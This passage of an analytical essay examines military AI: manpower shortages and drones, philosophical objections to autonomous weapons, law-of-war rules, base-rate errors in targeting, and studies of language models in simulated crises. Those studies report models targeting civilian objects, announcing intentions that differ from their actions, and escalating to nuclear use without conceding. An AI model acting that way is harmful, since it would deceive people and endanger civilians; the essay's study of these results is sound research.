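The argument is also about the value of people, not their number. If good judgment becomes scarcer and more valuable, an army might need 5,000 excellent officers more than 50,000 average soldiers. Goldfarb and Lindsay do expect AI to spread decisions through the ranks, so that even a corporal has to weigh politics and reprogram machines in the field. That would raise the standard for recruits, but not necessarily the number an army needs.

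The AI agents of 2026 weaken part of Goldfarb and Lindsay's case. In 2020, they could reasonably describe recent progress in AI as only better prediction. Agents now plan and carry out long pieces of work, including writing and repairing software, with little supervision. The corporal they describe as also being a "talented hacker" could leave much of the hacking to an agent, and a headquarters could probably do more of its planning and paperwork with fewer staff.

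Other parts hold up better. An agent can suggest which of two villages to defend, but somebody still has to decide what the war is for and how many civilian deaths a victory is worth. Better reasoning can't supply facts that nobody has collected, and enemies will try to fool agents just as the North Vietnamese fooled the American sensors. But an army could need far fewer people to make judgments if a few people at the top can explain their aims well enough for agents to apply them to new situations.

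### Countries that are short of recruits

South Korea has one of the most severe shortages of soldiers. Its armed forces fell by about a fifth in six years, to around 450,000 in July 2025, largely because there were far fewer 20-year-old men to conscript. North Korea has more than a million troops. The South's defence plans rely on teams of soldiers and uncrewed machines to fill the gap, but in 2025 its defence ministry still considered itself about 50,000 troops short, so its planners evidently didn't think machines had made up the difference yet.

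Japan's forces are all volunteers, and in March 2025 they had about 220,000 people for 247,000 posts. Japan's 2022 defence plan replaces the army's attack and observation helicopters with drones. That removes two-person crews from the air, but American experience with Reaper drones suggests it won't remove nearly as many people from the ground. Neither country has tested its plans in a war.

Ukraine has been building more machines to make up for having fewer soldiers than Russia. President Zelensky put Ukraine's forces at 880,000 in January 2025, a few months after Russia set itself a target of 1.5 million active troops. In May 2025, he said Russia was taking in 40,000 to 45,000 men a month and Ukraine 25,000 to 27,000. Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, said it had 1.5 times as many FPV drones in action as Russia in June 2026 (ArmyInform's *Ukraine holds 1.5-to-1 FPV drone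 advantage over Russia* (2026)). Ukraine also wants robots to take over all of its front-line supply runs.

Ukraine has kept Russia's larger army from breaking through for years, which is good evidence that machines can partly make up for a shortage of people. Ukraine also had Western weapons and the advantage of defending, which is usually easier than attacking. Its leaders are still looking for more people. The Ukrainian Ground Forces state in *Unmanned and Robotic Systems* that victory depends "not on sheer numbers but on technology and adaptability", but their recruiters are "urgently looking for" ground robot operators.

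Russia relies more openly on numbers of soldiers and offers recruits large payments, but it is also building up its drone units. Estonia's Foreign Intelligence Service expects uncrewed systems to remain a priority for Russia and lists units planned across Russia's armed forces. At least for now, Russia is using machines to add to its mass army rather than replace it.

Ukraine's strategy assumes that this mass army can run out of men. Brovdi orders his pilots to aim at soldiers rather than vehicles or equipment at least 30 per cent of the time, because Russia can train and equip recruits only so fast. Syrskyi said in June 2026 that Ukrainian drones had eliminated 12,500 more Russian soldiers since January than Russia had recruited (The Odessa Journal's *Oleksandr Syrskyi*). If Russia was still recruiting about 40,000 a month, the claimed losses exceeded recruitment by only about 6 per cent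 over five months, and a small overcount of losses would account for the whole difference.

Even so, killing Russian infantrymen faster than Russia can recruit them makes sense as a strategy only if people are still a bottleneck for Russia. If drones could replace its infantry, those losses would do it little harm. Drone crews are also a bottleneck. Syrskyi said that Ukraine hit about 10,000 Russian drone operators' positions in May. Ferguson quotes the drone analyst Zak Kallenborn, who predicted in 2020 that as robots reduce the number of people in a war, "the fight will increasingly focus on those [humans] that remain".

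## Is it wrong in itself for a machine to decide to kill?

Many objections to autonomous weapons concern things that machines can't yet do. The Strategy Bridge's *The Awkwardness of the Dignity Objection to Autonomous Weapons* (2018) follows the International Committee of the Red Cross in separating these from ethical objections that don't depend on technology. As Rosert and Sauer point out in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, if people condemn a weapon only because it can't tell civilians from soldiers, it becomes acceptable once it can. The roboticist Ronald Arkin claims that robots could behave better than human soldiers. This section assumes for now only that they make no more mistakes than human soldiers do.

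An invented case can test the remaining objections. At three in the morning, an unarmed labourer takes a short cut across a closed border strip with a spade on his shoulder. A sentry gun turns towards him. He hears the motor and runs back, but the gun's software has classed the spade as a rifle, and the gun shoots him dead. A lieutenant had switched the gun on at dusk and gone to bed, so the human was out of the loop. Human guards there would have made this kind of mistake just as often.

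### Responsibility

The people who make or operate an ordinary machine can be held responsible for what it does because they can predict its behavior. Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that this is not true of machines that learn. He thought society had to either give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or face a responsibility gap. In war, this gap means that a machine could kill someone wrongfully and nobody could fairly be blamed.

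Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, used the same idea to argue against autonomous weapons. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. An army may use a weapon only if somebody can fairly answer for the deaths it causes.
2. The programmers can't, because the machine learns and may make choices that they neither predicted nor encouraged.
3. The commander can't, because orders influence what the machine does but don't determine it.
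4. The machine can't, because nobody can punish a thing that doesn't suffer.
5. So an army may not use the weapon.

Sparrow defends the first premise by saying that an army treats people "like vermin" if it kills them without anyone answering for it. He adds that the relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. The manufacturer would tell the labourer's widow that the manual warned about long tools, and the lieutenant would tell her that he never chose her husband as a target.

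The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* defends punishing the machine, but Sparrow has a good answer. If a machine could suffer in a way that made punishment meaningful, we would have to care about its death as much as a soldier's. Sending it to fight in a soldier's place would then have no moral benefit.

The premise about the commander is the weakest. Sparrow accepts that an officer is responsible for artillery shells that miss their target, because the officer took that risk by ordering the guns to fire. He thinks an autonomous weapon is different because it chooses its own targets, and he compares it to a child soldier, who acts on his own but is too young to be held responsible.

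Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, reply that the comparison supports the opposite conclusion. Joseph Kony's Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children in and around northern Uganda, and Simpson and Müller have no doubt that Kony is responsible for the killings those children carried out. An adult who gives a weapon to a child not competent to use it is negligent, even if the child is nearly competent.

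This is convincing about reckless commanders, but the lieutenant's gun is as accurate as human guards. Simpson and Müller accept that sometimes nobody is to blame for a death. They give the example of engineers who build a bridge to a sensible standard. If a once-in-300-years rain brings it down, people may die although nobody did anything wrong, because the extra money for a stronger bridge could do more good elsewhere. (The comparison isn't perfect, since nobody chooses the rain the way an army chooses to put a gun on the border.) They would allow killer robots if civilians on the other side face a lower risk of unjust death than they would from an all-human force, and if that risk is as low as the technology allows.

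The lieutenant's gun fails the first condition. If guards would kill ten innocent people a year, the people who live near the border gain from a gun that kills six, but only the guards gain from one that kills ten.

Reducing the total number of deaths may not be enough either. Simpson and Müller object to a policy that would cut expected deaths in a population of 20 million from 40 to 11, because it would make one million of those people five times as likely to die. A sentry gun that rarely shot anyone by mistake except people carrying spades would similarly concentrate the risk on farm labourers. Simpson and Müller's slogan, "Regulate; don't ban", makes their position sound more permissive than it is.

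In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens suggest that a person of high enough standing could sign a "blank check", accepting responsibility in advance for whatever the robots do. If a robot gun then shot a woman's husband, she would know who had accepted responsibility, and a general who had signed would have a strong motive to test the guns. But he could accept blame without deserving it, and he might still be unable to tell her why the gun shot her husband.

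Burri (2018), quoted in *A case for "killer robots"*, has a better answer. He argues that a conscientious commander can use robots permissibly by deploying them only where they can recognise whom they may kill. The lieutenant didn't choose the labourer, but he controlled the decision to leave the gun running all night on a strip that labourers might cross, and a court can ask whether that decision was careless. If it wasn't, the death is an accident of a kind that armies already accept from human guards. The responsibility argument is therefore a good reason for strict rules about who answers for each weapon, but a much weaker reason for a ban.

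### Dignity

Even if the lieutenant answers for the death, nobody looked at the labourer and decided that he should die. The philosopher Peter Asaro (2012) and Christof Heyns (2013), a former United Nations special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, think this is wrong however accurate the gun is. Sharkey (2018), in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*, sets out both views. Asaro argues that the laws of war need interpretation, unlike the rules of chess, and that taking a life requires an informed and considered human judgement. Heyns argues that an autonomous weapon reduces a person to "an object that has to be destroyed", with no chance of appealing to anyone's humanity. Their common argument is roughly this:

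1. Killing a person is compatible with his dignity only if the decision comes from someone who can grasp what a life is.
2. A machine can't grasp this.
3. So leaving the decision to a machine violates his dignity, even if it picks its targets perfectly.

A human guard might have seen a frightened man running away and held his fire. Another guard might have been drunk or out for revenge, and in this example human guards kill innocent people as often as the gun does. The dignity argument therefore has to rest on something wrong with the way the labourer died, not on his chances of surviving.

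Critics question whether other weapons are any better. A shell doesn't understand what a life is either, and the gunner may never learn whom it killed. *Robots and Respect: A Response to Robert Sparrow*, a 2016 reply to a later article by Sparrow, calls the distinction between autonomous weapons and widely accepted ones "illusory". Sharkey sees many strong reasons for a ban on autonomous weapons, but concludes that other weapons violate dignity too.

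Defenders of the dignity argument can easily condemn mines too. Sparrow does, partly because nobody takes responsibility for deciding whom a mine kills, and many countries have banned anti-personnel mines. Artillery is a much harder case. When gunners shell a wood because there are enemy soldiers in it, nobody makes a judgement about each soldier. If the first premise requires such a judgement, much ordinary artillery fire is wrong too. If it requires only a general decision about a place, the lieutenant made that decision when he switched on the gun.

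Birnbacher (2016), in *Are autonomous weapons systems a threat to human dignity?*, calls dignity "an essentially open concept" that allows fierce opponents to use the same words. According to Sharkey, he wants to restrict it to a short list of individual rights, such as the right not to suffer severe humiliation, and denies that autonomous weapons violate civilians' dignity just by making the decision to kill. He does think the dread of living under such weapons could violate their dignity. The labourer's neighbours may well feel that dread, but Sharkey points out that drones with human pilots can cause it too.

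Several writers have tried to explain what is special about robots. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, suggest that when soldiers give up their right not to be targeted, they give permission only to other human beings, who can't pass it on to a robot. This would distinguish a robot from a shell that a person fires. But it is unclear why the permission should have that limit, since recruits don't normally specify who or what may shoot at them. The argument also doesn't apply to the labourer, who never gave anyone permission to shoot him.

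In *Robots and respect*, the article that prompted the 2016 reply, Sparrow admits that the strongest form of his argument works only if the robot itself does the killing. If the robot is just a means officers use to kill, whether it shows disrespect depends largely on convention. Simpson and Müller expect this convention to change as people get used to robots, as they got used to artillery and self-checkout terminals. Familiarity is a poor guide to what is right, and Sharkey recalls that many societies once accepted slavery. But familiarity does matter if the only thing wrong with robots is that people find them insulting, because people may stop doing so.

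*Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity* proposes that a weapon respects dignity if and only if it acts as a responsible combatant would. If a responsible guard would have waited for the labourer to turn round, the gun failed to respect his dignity. The standard is sensible, but a good enough machine could meet it, so it does not support the claim that machines should never decide to kill.

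The dignity arguments are still disputed. Haiden argues in *Non-conscious on conscious violence* (2025) that the main ones don't show that a killing by a non-conscious machine necessarily violates dignity. Zając, in *No Right To Mercy* (2020), interprets such arguments as claiming moral rights for combatants that humanitarian law doesn't now include. If the running man had been an enemy soldier who hadn't surrendered, a human guard could normally have shot him lawfully. Governments could give him a right to have a human make that decision, and there may be good reasons to do so. But this would be a new rule of war, and appealing to dignity doesn't show that he already has such a right.

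### Reasons

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser (2015) wanted an objection that would apply to any autonomous weapon, however advanced. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should we stop killer robots?* (2015) explains that they thought earlier objections depended too much on the shortcomings of particular machines. Their argument can be put like this:

1. Whoever makes a decision about life and death should make it for the right reasons, and not merely arrive at the right answer.
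2. A machine can't act for reasons.
3. So there is something wrong with giving it such decisions, even if its answers are as good as a person's.

The three philosophers ask us to imagine an army that recruits sociopaths, who follow the rules but don't care that they are killing people. Most of us would be uneasy about this. Some of the unease probably comes from a suspicion that the sociopaths will break the rules sooner or later, but some of it would probably remain even if we were sure they wouldn't. The philosophers think there is a strong reason against using autonomous weapons, but that large enough benefits could outweigh it.

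They also argue that nobody can reduce moral judgement to rules for a program to follow. Even if that is true, it's less of an obstacle now that programs learn from examples without anyone writing down all the rules. The argument about reasons is harder to answer with better engineering. A program can produce a sentence explaining why it fired, but that doesn't show it fired for that reason.

If a 19-year-old conscript guarded the fence in place of the gun, he might shoot the labourer because a sergeant told him to, because he was terrified, or because he wanted revenge for a friend's death. A careful judgement that the intruder threatened people he had a duty to protect would be a much better reason, but it may not be the usual one. *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* argues that a machine that can't act for the wrong reasons is morally preferable to soldiers who probably,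 but not certainly, act for the right ones. On this view, if reasons are all that matter, the case for preferring soldiers depends on an idealised picture of them.

Defenders can reply that the conscript is at least able to act for the right reasons, and that an army can train him to. This is probably their best reply, but it doesn't help the labourer much if the conscript shoots him out of fear.

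A rifle has no reasons for killing either, but nobody objects to that, because the person who fires it has them. The same article considers whether an autonomous weapon could express its commander's reasons. The lieutenant's reason, to keep armed infiltrators out of a village, was a good one, but it had nothing to do with this particular man.

So the argument works only if the gun makes its own decision, unlike a rifle, but does so without reasons, unlike a person. It isn't obvious that anything fits this description. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* rejects both this argument and Sparrow's, claiming that they rest on an incoherent assumption. In *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons* (2024), the philosopher James Simpson also considers the argument about reasons unsound.

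### Unnecessary risk

Strawser had earlier made a well-known argument in favour of drones. In "Moral Predators" (2010), he argued that commanders have a duty to avoid unnecessary risk to their own soldiers:

1. A commander who orders someone to do something good must not expose that person to deadly risk, unless the risk helps to achieve the goal in a way that safer means can't.
2. Drones can do some military jobs without putting a crew in danger.
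3. So commanders have a duty to use drones for those jobs, as long as doing so is just and doesn't make the world worse.

1000-Word Philosophy's *The Ethics of Drone Strikes* (2014) quotes his view that drones merely extend "a long historical trajectory" of moving fighters away from their enemies. The principle is hard to reject. An officer who has a bomb-disposal robot needs a very good reason to send a man to defuse the bomb by hand. A guard on the border strip is an easy target for a sniper, so the lieutenant has a strong reason to replace him with a gun.

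The condition about justice also means that the duty to protect the guards wouldn't justify the gun if it made them safer but killed more labourers.

Strawser's argument supports moving soldiers out of danger but not letting machines decide for them. A guard who steers the gun from a safe distance is already out of the sniper's sight, so letting the gun fire on its own makes him little safer. The idea of autonomous drones frightens Strawser, who told UConn Today in *Zeroing in on Drones*, "You need to have a human agent involved who's morally responsible."

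Blog of the APA's *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022) extends the duty to remote operators. On its account, they are physically safe but can still suffer psychological and moral harm, which is a reason to let machines kill without them. Someone who shot the labourer by remote control might indeed never get over it. But Strawser's principle is about deadly risk, and an army can give operators shorter shifts and better care before it takes the decision away from them. The operator's distress would also come from understanding that she had killed an innocent man. Asaro and Heyns want whoever decides to kill to have that understanding, so it would be strange to treat her distress only as an injury to prevent.

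### An operator in a distant bunker

Suppose the gun can't fire until a sergeant in a bunker ten kilometres away has looked at the camera picture and approved the shot. She might also mistake the spade for a rifle, and the labourer might still die.

The sergeant, however, could answer for her decision, and her superiors could answer for her training and orders. Sparrow accepts that human approval of every attack avoids his dilemma in the short to medium term, though he expects armies to drop this requirement eventually because machines will be faster and enemies will attack the radio link. The arrangement also means that no guard has to stand where a sniper can shoot him. The sergeant knows what a life is and can act for the right reasons, even if she sometimes doesn't. The labourer could try to reach her by dropping the spade and raising his hands, much as two Russian soldiers reached a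 Ukrainian robot operator with a cardboard sign in 2025.

None of these arguments requires a human at the front. The first three support having a person make the decision, and the fourth supports keeping that person out of danger. But a sergeant who approves everything the software suggests isn't really making the decision. Sparrow gives the example of a fighter pilot whose computer marks other aircraft as friend or foe. If the pilot has to rely on the label and it is wrong, it is again unclear who is responsible.

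Some other objections do require soldiers to be in danger. Simpson and Müller cite the legal scholar Paul Kahn, who argued in 2002 that combatants have a right to injure each other only while both sides are at risk. Sharkey reports a related claim by Ulgen (2016) that autonomous weapons deny people's equality, because those who use them escape a danger their targets still face. If Kahn is right, the sergeant in her bunker is no improvement on the unattended gun, and long-range artillery is also wrong whenever the enemy can't hit back. Simpson and Müller think other philosophers have already answered him convincingly. Strawser's principle suggests one answer. A commander who put a guard back at the fence just to give the enemy a fair chance of killing him would risk the guard's life without making the labourer any safer.

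## Would machines use force more lawfully and safely than soldiers?

The example of the sentry gun on the border strip assumed that the gun killed innocent people as often as human guards did. Real machines might kill them less often or more often. Ronald Arkin thinks machines could follow the law of war better than soldiers do, while Noel Sharkey, a professor of artificial intelligence (AI) and robotics at Sheffield, doubts that they could follow it at all.

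### Three rules for an attack

The law of war has three main rules about attacks, and each requires whoever fires to know different things.

**Distinction** means attacking only fighters and military objects. Soldiers who are surrendering, unconscious or too badly wounded to fight are protected, and so are civilians who aren't taking a direct part in the fighting. In case of doubt, the attacker has to presume that a person is a civilian. So a machine can't pick targets just by looking for men with rifles. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross, gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. A camera would show the same theft whether he wants the weapons for himself or is taking them to the enemy, but he keeps his protection only in the first case. In the second, soldiers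 may shoot him while he does it.

Surrender is also difficult to recognize, because it has no single agreed sign. Some governments treat a white flag as surrender and others as a request to talk. A soldier laying down his rifle may look to a sensor much like one about to raise it. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) similarly argues that a soldier can tell frightened civilians from threatening fighters only by understanding their intentions.

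**Proportionality** forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage. A machine would have to estimate who is near the target and what harm might follow later, for example if a hospital loses its power. It would also have to estimate the attack's military value. Destroying a bridge may matter a great deal on the morning the enemy plans to cross it and hardly at all a day later. Someone or something then has to weigh deaths against military advantage, and the law gives no formula for doing so.

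An attacker must take **precautions** to spare civilians. This means doing everything feasible to check the target, choosing a weapon and a moment that reduce the harm, warning civilians if circumstances permit, and calling off the attack after learning that it would be unlawful. A machine would need to detect when its information is inadequate and gather more. The ICRC adds that if another weapon would let a person step in and prevent harm, the law may require the attacker to use that weapon instead.

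The ICRC holds that people must make all these judgements. With an autonomous weapon, they have to make the judgements early, because the commander doesn't know whom the weapon will attack or when. At dusk, the lieutenant would have to consider everyone who might cross the strip before dawn.

### Arkin's case for robots

Arkin argues in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* that robots could behave better than soldiers, though he doesn't expect them to be perfect. His best reason is that a robot doesn't need to protect itself. If a man at a checkpoint reaches into his coat, a soldier who waits to see what he pulls out may die. An army can program a robot to wait, because it can replace the robot.

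Robots also don't get angry or frightened. People under stress tend to fit new information into the story they already believe. Arkin thinks this helps explain why the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. He expects robots to combine information from more sensors, faster than a person could. They might also make the soldiers beside them behave better, by recording and reporting what those soldiers do.

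As evidence of how soldiers behave, Arkin uses a US Army survey, Office of the U.S. Army Surgeon General's *Mental Health Advisory Team (MHAT) IV Operation Iraqi Freedom 05-07* (2006). The team surveyed 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines, according to Los Angeles Times' *Long tours in Iraq may be a minefield for mental health*. It was the first survey in the series to ask about battlefield ethics, as U.S. Army's *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings* notes. The answers were bad:

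- About 10 per cent said they had hit or kicked a noncombatant, or damaged Iraqi property, when it wasn't necessary.
- 17 per cent agreed that troops should treat all noncombatants as insurgents.
- Only 47 per cent of soldiers and 38 per cent of Marines agreed that noncombatants deserved dignity and respect.
- 45 per cent of soldiers and 60 per cent of Marines did not agree that they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent noncombatant.

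The true rate of misconduct was probably higher, since some people won't admit to it. But most of these figures concern attitudes, and the one about conduct counts soldiers who broke furniture together with soldiers who kicked civilians. None of them measures how often soldiers shot people unlawfully, which is the number we would need to compare soldiers with an armed robot.

The survey also suggests cheaper remedies than robots, such as clearer orders and shorter tours of duty. Angry soldiers were about twice as likely to mistreat people, and more than a quarter of respondents did not agree that their officers and sergeants had made it clear that mistreatment was forbidden.

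Some of what Arkin counts as human failings, such as reluctance to fire, protects people. He cites interviews with 400 American soldiers in the Second World War, of whom only 15 per cent had fired at enemy positions during an engagement, though that figure is disputed. A robot wouldn't have this reluctance. His list of reasons why people kill civilians also includes punishing a population and gaining a strategic advantage. Commanders as well as individual soldiers can act for these reasons, and a robot without any desire for revenge could still carry out an order to kill civilians.

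Arkin is more cautious than some accounts suggest. In his own article, he calls building robots that behave more ethically than people "no simple task", and he lists telling combatants from noncombatants among the "daunting problems remaining". The Hannah Arendt Center's *Are we losing our humanity when we turn to machines?* (2011), however, quotes him as calling it "fairly easy" to build such robots. In a later exchange, Arkin wrote that he did not favour lethal autonomous weapons as such and would limit them to specialised missions, such as clearing rooms, countering snipers or guarding a perimeter, and to high-intensity wars between states.

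### Sharkey's objections

Noel Sharkey (2012), in *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare*, pointed out that Arkin's proposed software did not recognise anyone. It was meant to apply rules to information from other systems, which nobody had yet built. The software had no way to tell "a granny in a wheelchair" from a tank. (Amanda Sharkey, whose work on dignity came up earlier, is a different author.)

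He thought robots lacked three things that distinction requires: good enough sensors and vision, a definition of "civilian" that a programmer could write as code, and common sense about what happens on a battlefield. His example was the Harpy, an Israeli weapon that circles until it detects an enemy radar and then dives into it. The Harpy can check whether the radar's signal is friendly, but not whether the radar is on the roof of a school.

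Some of this is out of date. Sharkey thought that limited visual discrimination might take up to fifty years, but software now recognises objects far better than he expected. Programs that learn from examples also don't need a written definition of a civilian. But somebody still has to label the examples, and that person can't work out the right label for the weapons thief from a photograph.

His objection about proportionality has held up better. He distinguishes the easy problem of choosing the bomb that does the least harm from the hard problem of deciding whether to attack at all. If there are 200 children in a school near the target, software might find a bomb that kills 50 of them instead of all 200. That solves the easy problem, but it doesn't show that killing 50 children is acceptable.

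Sharkey also objects to calling robots "ethical" or "humane". If a court made the owner of a care home install a thermostat so that the residents don't freeze, nobody would call the thermostat ethical. This warning about language is sensible and may stop an officer from trusting a robot too much. But it doesn't refute Arkin's main claim, because a robot could still use force more lawfully than a soldier, just as a thermostat can keep people warmer than a careless owner would.

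### Why an accurate system can be wrong half the time

Suppose a district has 1,000 people, 20 of whom are fighters. A system finds 95 per cent of the fighters and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the civilians. It therefore flags 19 fighters and about 20 of the 980 civilians, so about half its targets are civilians. The manufacturer could still truthfully advertise that the system classifies 98 per cent of people correctly.

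The share of wrong targets is

W = f(1 − p) / [f(1 − p) + sp]

where p is the share of fighters in the population, s is the share of fighters the system finds, and f is the share of civilians it wrongly flags. If s stays at 95 per cent and f at 2 per cent, the result depends entirely on where the army uses the system.

| Fighters among 1,000 people | Fighters flagged | Civilians flagged | Share of targets that are wrong |
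|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 475 | 10 | 2% |
| 200 | 190 | 16 | 8% |
| 20 | 19 | about 20 | 51% |
| 2 | about 2 | about 20 | 91% |

A system that does well in trials near enemy trenches may therefore do very badly in a town, even if its sensors work equally well in both places. The sensors will probably work less well in a town, because it has more doorways, crowds and people carrying things that look like weapons. A quiet border can be as bad as a town, because on most nights the few people who cross it may all be civilians.

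With 20 fighters, the system would have to cut the share of civilians it wrongly flags from 2 per cent to about 0.1 per cent for only one target in 20 to be a civilian. One way is to make it fire only when it is nearly certain. If it then found half the fighters and wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of civilians, it would attack ten fighters and about one civilian. This example illustrates Arkin's point about caution, which is a real advantage of machines. But the system would miss the other ten fighters, and a commander who is losing men to them will want it to fire when it is less certain.

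By the same arithmetic, if frightened soldiers mistook 4 per cent of civilians for fighters, they would attack about 39 civilians where the original system attacks 20, and the system would be the better choice. We can't tell from the Iraq survey whether the soldiers' real figure is 4 per cent or 0.4 per cent. Another difference is that one guard may recognise a spade that another takes for a rifle, while 100 guns with the same software would probably all make the same mistake.

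### The Red Cross's proposed limits

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has called since 2021 for a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects people can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and on those that target people (*Autonomous weapons*). It would allow other autonomous weapons within limits. Under the fuller 2026 version of its position, they could attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships, and only where there are no civilians. The ICRC would also limit how long and over what area they operate, and require a person who can supervise them and switch them off.

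The ban on unpredictable weapons is easy to defend. If a weapon's software keeps learning after activation, the army's earlier tests may no longer describe the weapon accurately. The ICRC compares using an unpredictable weapon to firing blind. The word "sufficiently" in the ban leaves room for argument, but soldiers aren't fully predictable either, so any workable standard will need a similar word.

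The proposed ban on targeting people is based on how quickly their legal status can change. A fighter can become protected within seconds by collapsing or raising his hands. A tank remains a military object, and a submarine's sonar signature is hard to confuse with a merchant ship's. Trucks, like people, are harder to classify, so a weapon that targets the model of utility truck enemy soldiers use may hit one full of refugees.

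This is a good argument against weapons that match a person to a fixed profile of shape, heat and movement, which is how the ICRC describes autonomous weapons. It is weaker against software that keeps monitoring until it fires and can account for the surroundings. The ICRC says only humans can reliably judge the context of a surrender, but it supports this with examples, not a comparison of human and machine error rates.

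The ban would rule out most of the missions Arkin wants to allow. A robot guarding a perimeter would at least work in a place that civilians rarely enter. Clearing rooms is a much stranger choice, because a room may contain a family, and the robot would have only a moment to tell whether a man is reaching for a gun or for his child.

### Deception and pressure

Fighters will try to fool any system that decides whom to attack. The ICRC lists hacking, false signals and other countermeasures as reasons why autonomous weapons are less reliable in war than in peacetime. Sharkey noted that British teenagers could defeat surveillance cameras by wearing hoods. Neither source gives failure rates for modern weapons. The best measurements from 2025 and 2026 are of language models, which armies are considering as advisers and planners. A language model that recommends a target is not an autonomous weapon,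 but its bad advice can also lead to deaths.

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) tested three models in 90 simulated crises. All three broke the rule of distinction by targeting civilian objects, with breach rates from 16.7 to 66.7 per cent. The models were off the shelf, and an army would presumably add legal instructions and checks before using them. Still, the fourfold difference means the choice of supplier could affect how many civilians die.

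In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

GPT-5.2 crossed the threshold for using tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. In one game with a deadline, it mostly held back for 18 turns and then chose a large nuclear campaign. Gemini had correctly identified that GPT-5.2 tended to threaten more than it did, and therefore wrongly predicted a conventional attack. An army that relied on such a system to predict an enemy could be deceived in the same way.

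The games included eight ways to make concessions, from a minimal gesture to surrender, and no model ever used any of them. All three crossed the tactical nuclear threshold, in 64 to 86 per cent of their games depending on the model. Payne's count includes every option above that threshold, some of which are threats, so it may overstate how often the models used nuclear weapons.

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) found much less nuclear use in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. They gave eight models 151 scenarios, varied the country and the wording, and asked every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of answers, but chose nuclear threats in 8 to 22 per cent.

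Part of the difference between the two results comes from the length of Payne's games, which lasted about 16 turns on average. A model with a 2 per cent chance of nuclear use on each turn would use nuclear weapons at least once in about 27 per cent of such games, which is still far below Payne's figures. The rest of the difference probably comes from playing against an opponent, with a game to win and sometimes a deadline.

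The results of experiments like these depend heavily on the instructions. The prompt in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) says that the model's leaders expect it to win and that launching a nuclear weapon wins immediately, so a model that launches may just be playing the game well. But Jensen and colleagues report from the same research that some models recommend a strike far less often when they reason in Japanese than in English, and no commander would want advice that depends on the language a model reasons in.

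The most worrying result is that the models often gave different answers when asked the same question again. A model gave the same answer all five times to only 43 per cent of the escalation questions, and for 24 per cent it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asked once would not know that asking again might have produced the opposite advice. Consistency does not guarantee restraint, since Gemini was the most consistent model on these questions and also chose nuclear use most often.

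Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues gave people the same tests, so their results can't show that generals would do better. The models they tested are also no longer the newest. The studies are good evidence that an army should test a model repeatedly, with and without time pressure, before taking its advice.

### Petrov and the false alarm

Payne also built accidents into his games. A random rule occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one, and only that model was told it was an accident. Such accidents occurred in 86 per cent of the games. Opponents stepped back after only a quarter of nuclear moves, whether deliberate or accidental.

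The most famous real case of someone stepping back is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel whose job in 1983 was to alert his leaders if the warning system detected American nuclear missiles. The system reported missiles when there were none, and Petrov correctly declared a false alarm. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes this as an act of disobedience, in which Petrov trusted his intuition over procedure.

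Petrov's case shows that a warning system can fail at a dangerous moment and that a person can catch the mistake, but not that people usually do. We remember Petrov because he was right, and another officer with equally good intentions might have passed the alarm on. Petrov also may not have prevented a nuclear war, since his superiors might have doubted the report too.

Statistics also supported Petrov's judgement. Suppose a real attack comes on one night in 100,000, and the system gives a false alarm on one night in 1,000. Then there will be about 100 false alarms for every real one, so an officer who hears the alarm should expect it to be false. A program could do that calculation as well as Petrov could, but only if its designers thought of it. A person can notice that something is wrong even when the procedure leaves no room for doubt. But a person who can depart from procedure can also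 fire without orders, and we can't tell from one famous case which happens more often.

A larger set of cases would help answer this question. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) argues that the great powers avoided war with each other during the Cold War because they managed to de-escalate, not because the risk was low. If so, there should be other near misses to study, including some in which machines were right and people were wrong. The paper also predicts that AI will make future crises easier to manage by improving early warning, but harder to manage by spreading disinformation that keeps governments from understanding each other.

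### What better machines would fix

Better machines would resolve most of Sharkey's objection about sensors and much of his objection about common sense. They could learn to tell a spade from a rifle at night and to recognise the usual signs of surrender. They could also answer consistently when asked the same question twice. If they eventually did all this more reliably than soldiers, the Red Cross's legal argument against targeting people would be much weaker, although its ethical concerns would remain.

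Deception would be harder to remove, because the enemy would get better at it too. Some facts will be missing however good the camera is, such as why the thief wants the weapons, though better software can at least hold fire when such facts are missing. A machine can apply a limit on civilian deaths, but somebody would still have to choose the limit, which is the hard part of proportionality. Better performance also wouldn't answer the objections about responsibility, dignity and reasons.

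An army could learn a lot by running the software alongside its own guards for a year, with the gun disconnected, and counting how many civilians each would have shot. The trial would probably make the software look slightly safer than it is, because people have little reason to try to deceive a gun that can't fire.

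## What counts as human control, and can it survive the speed of machines?

The sergeant who approves shots from a distant bunker needs more than a button to really decide who is shot. The other things she needs are usually called "meaningful human control", a phrase first used to criticize British policy.

### Where the phrase came from

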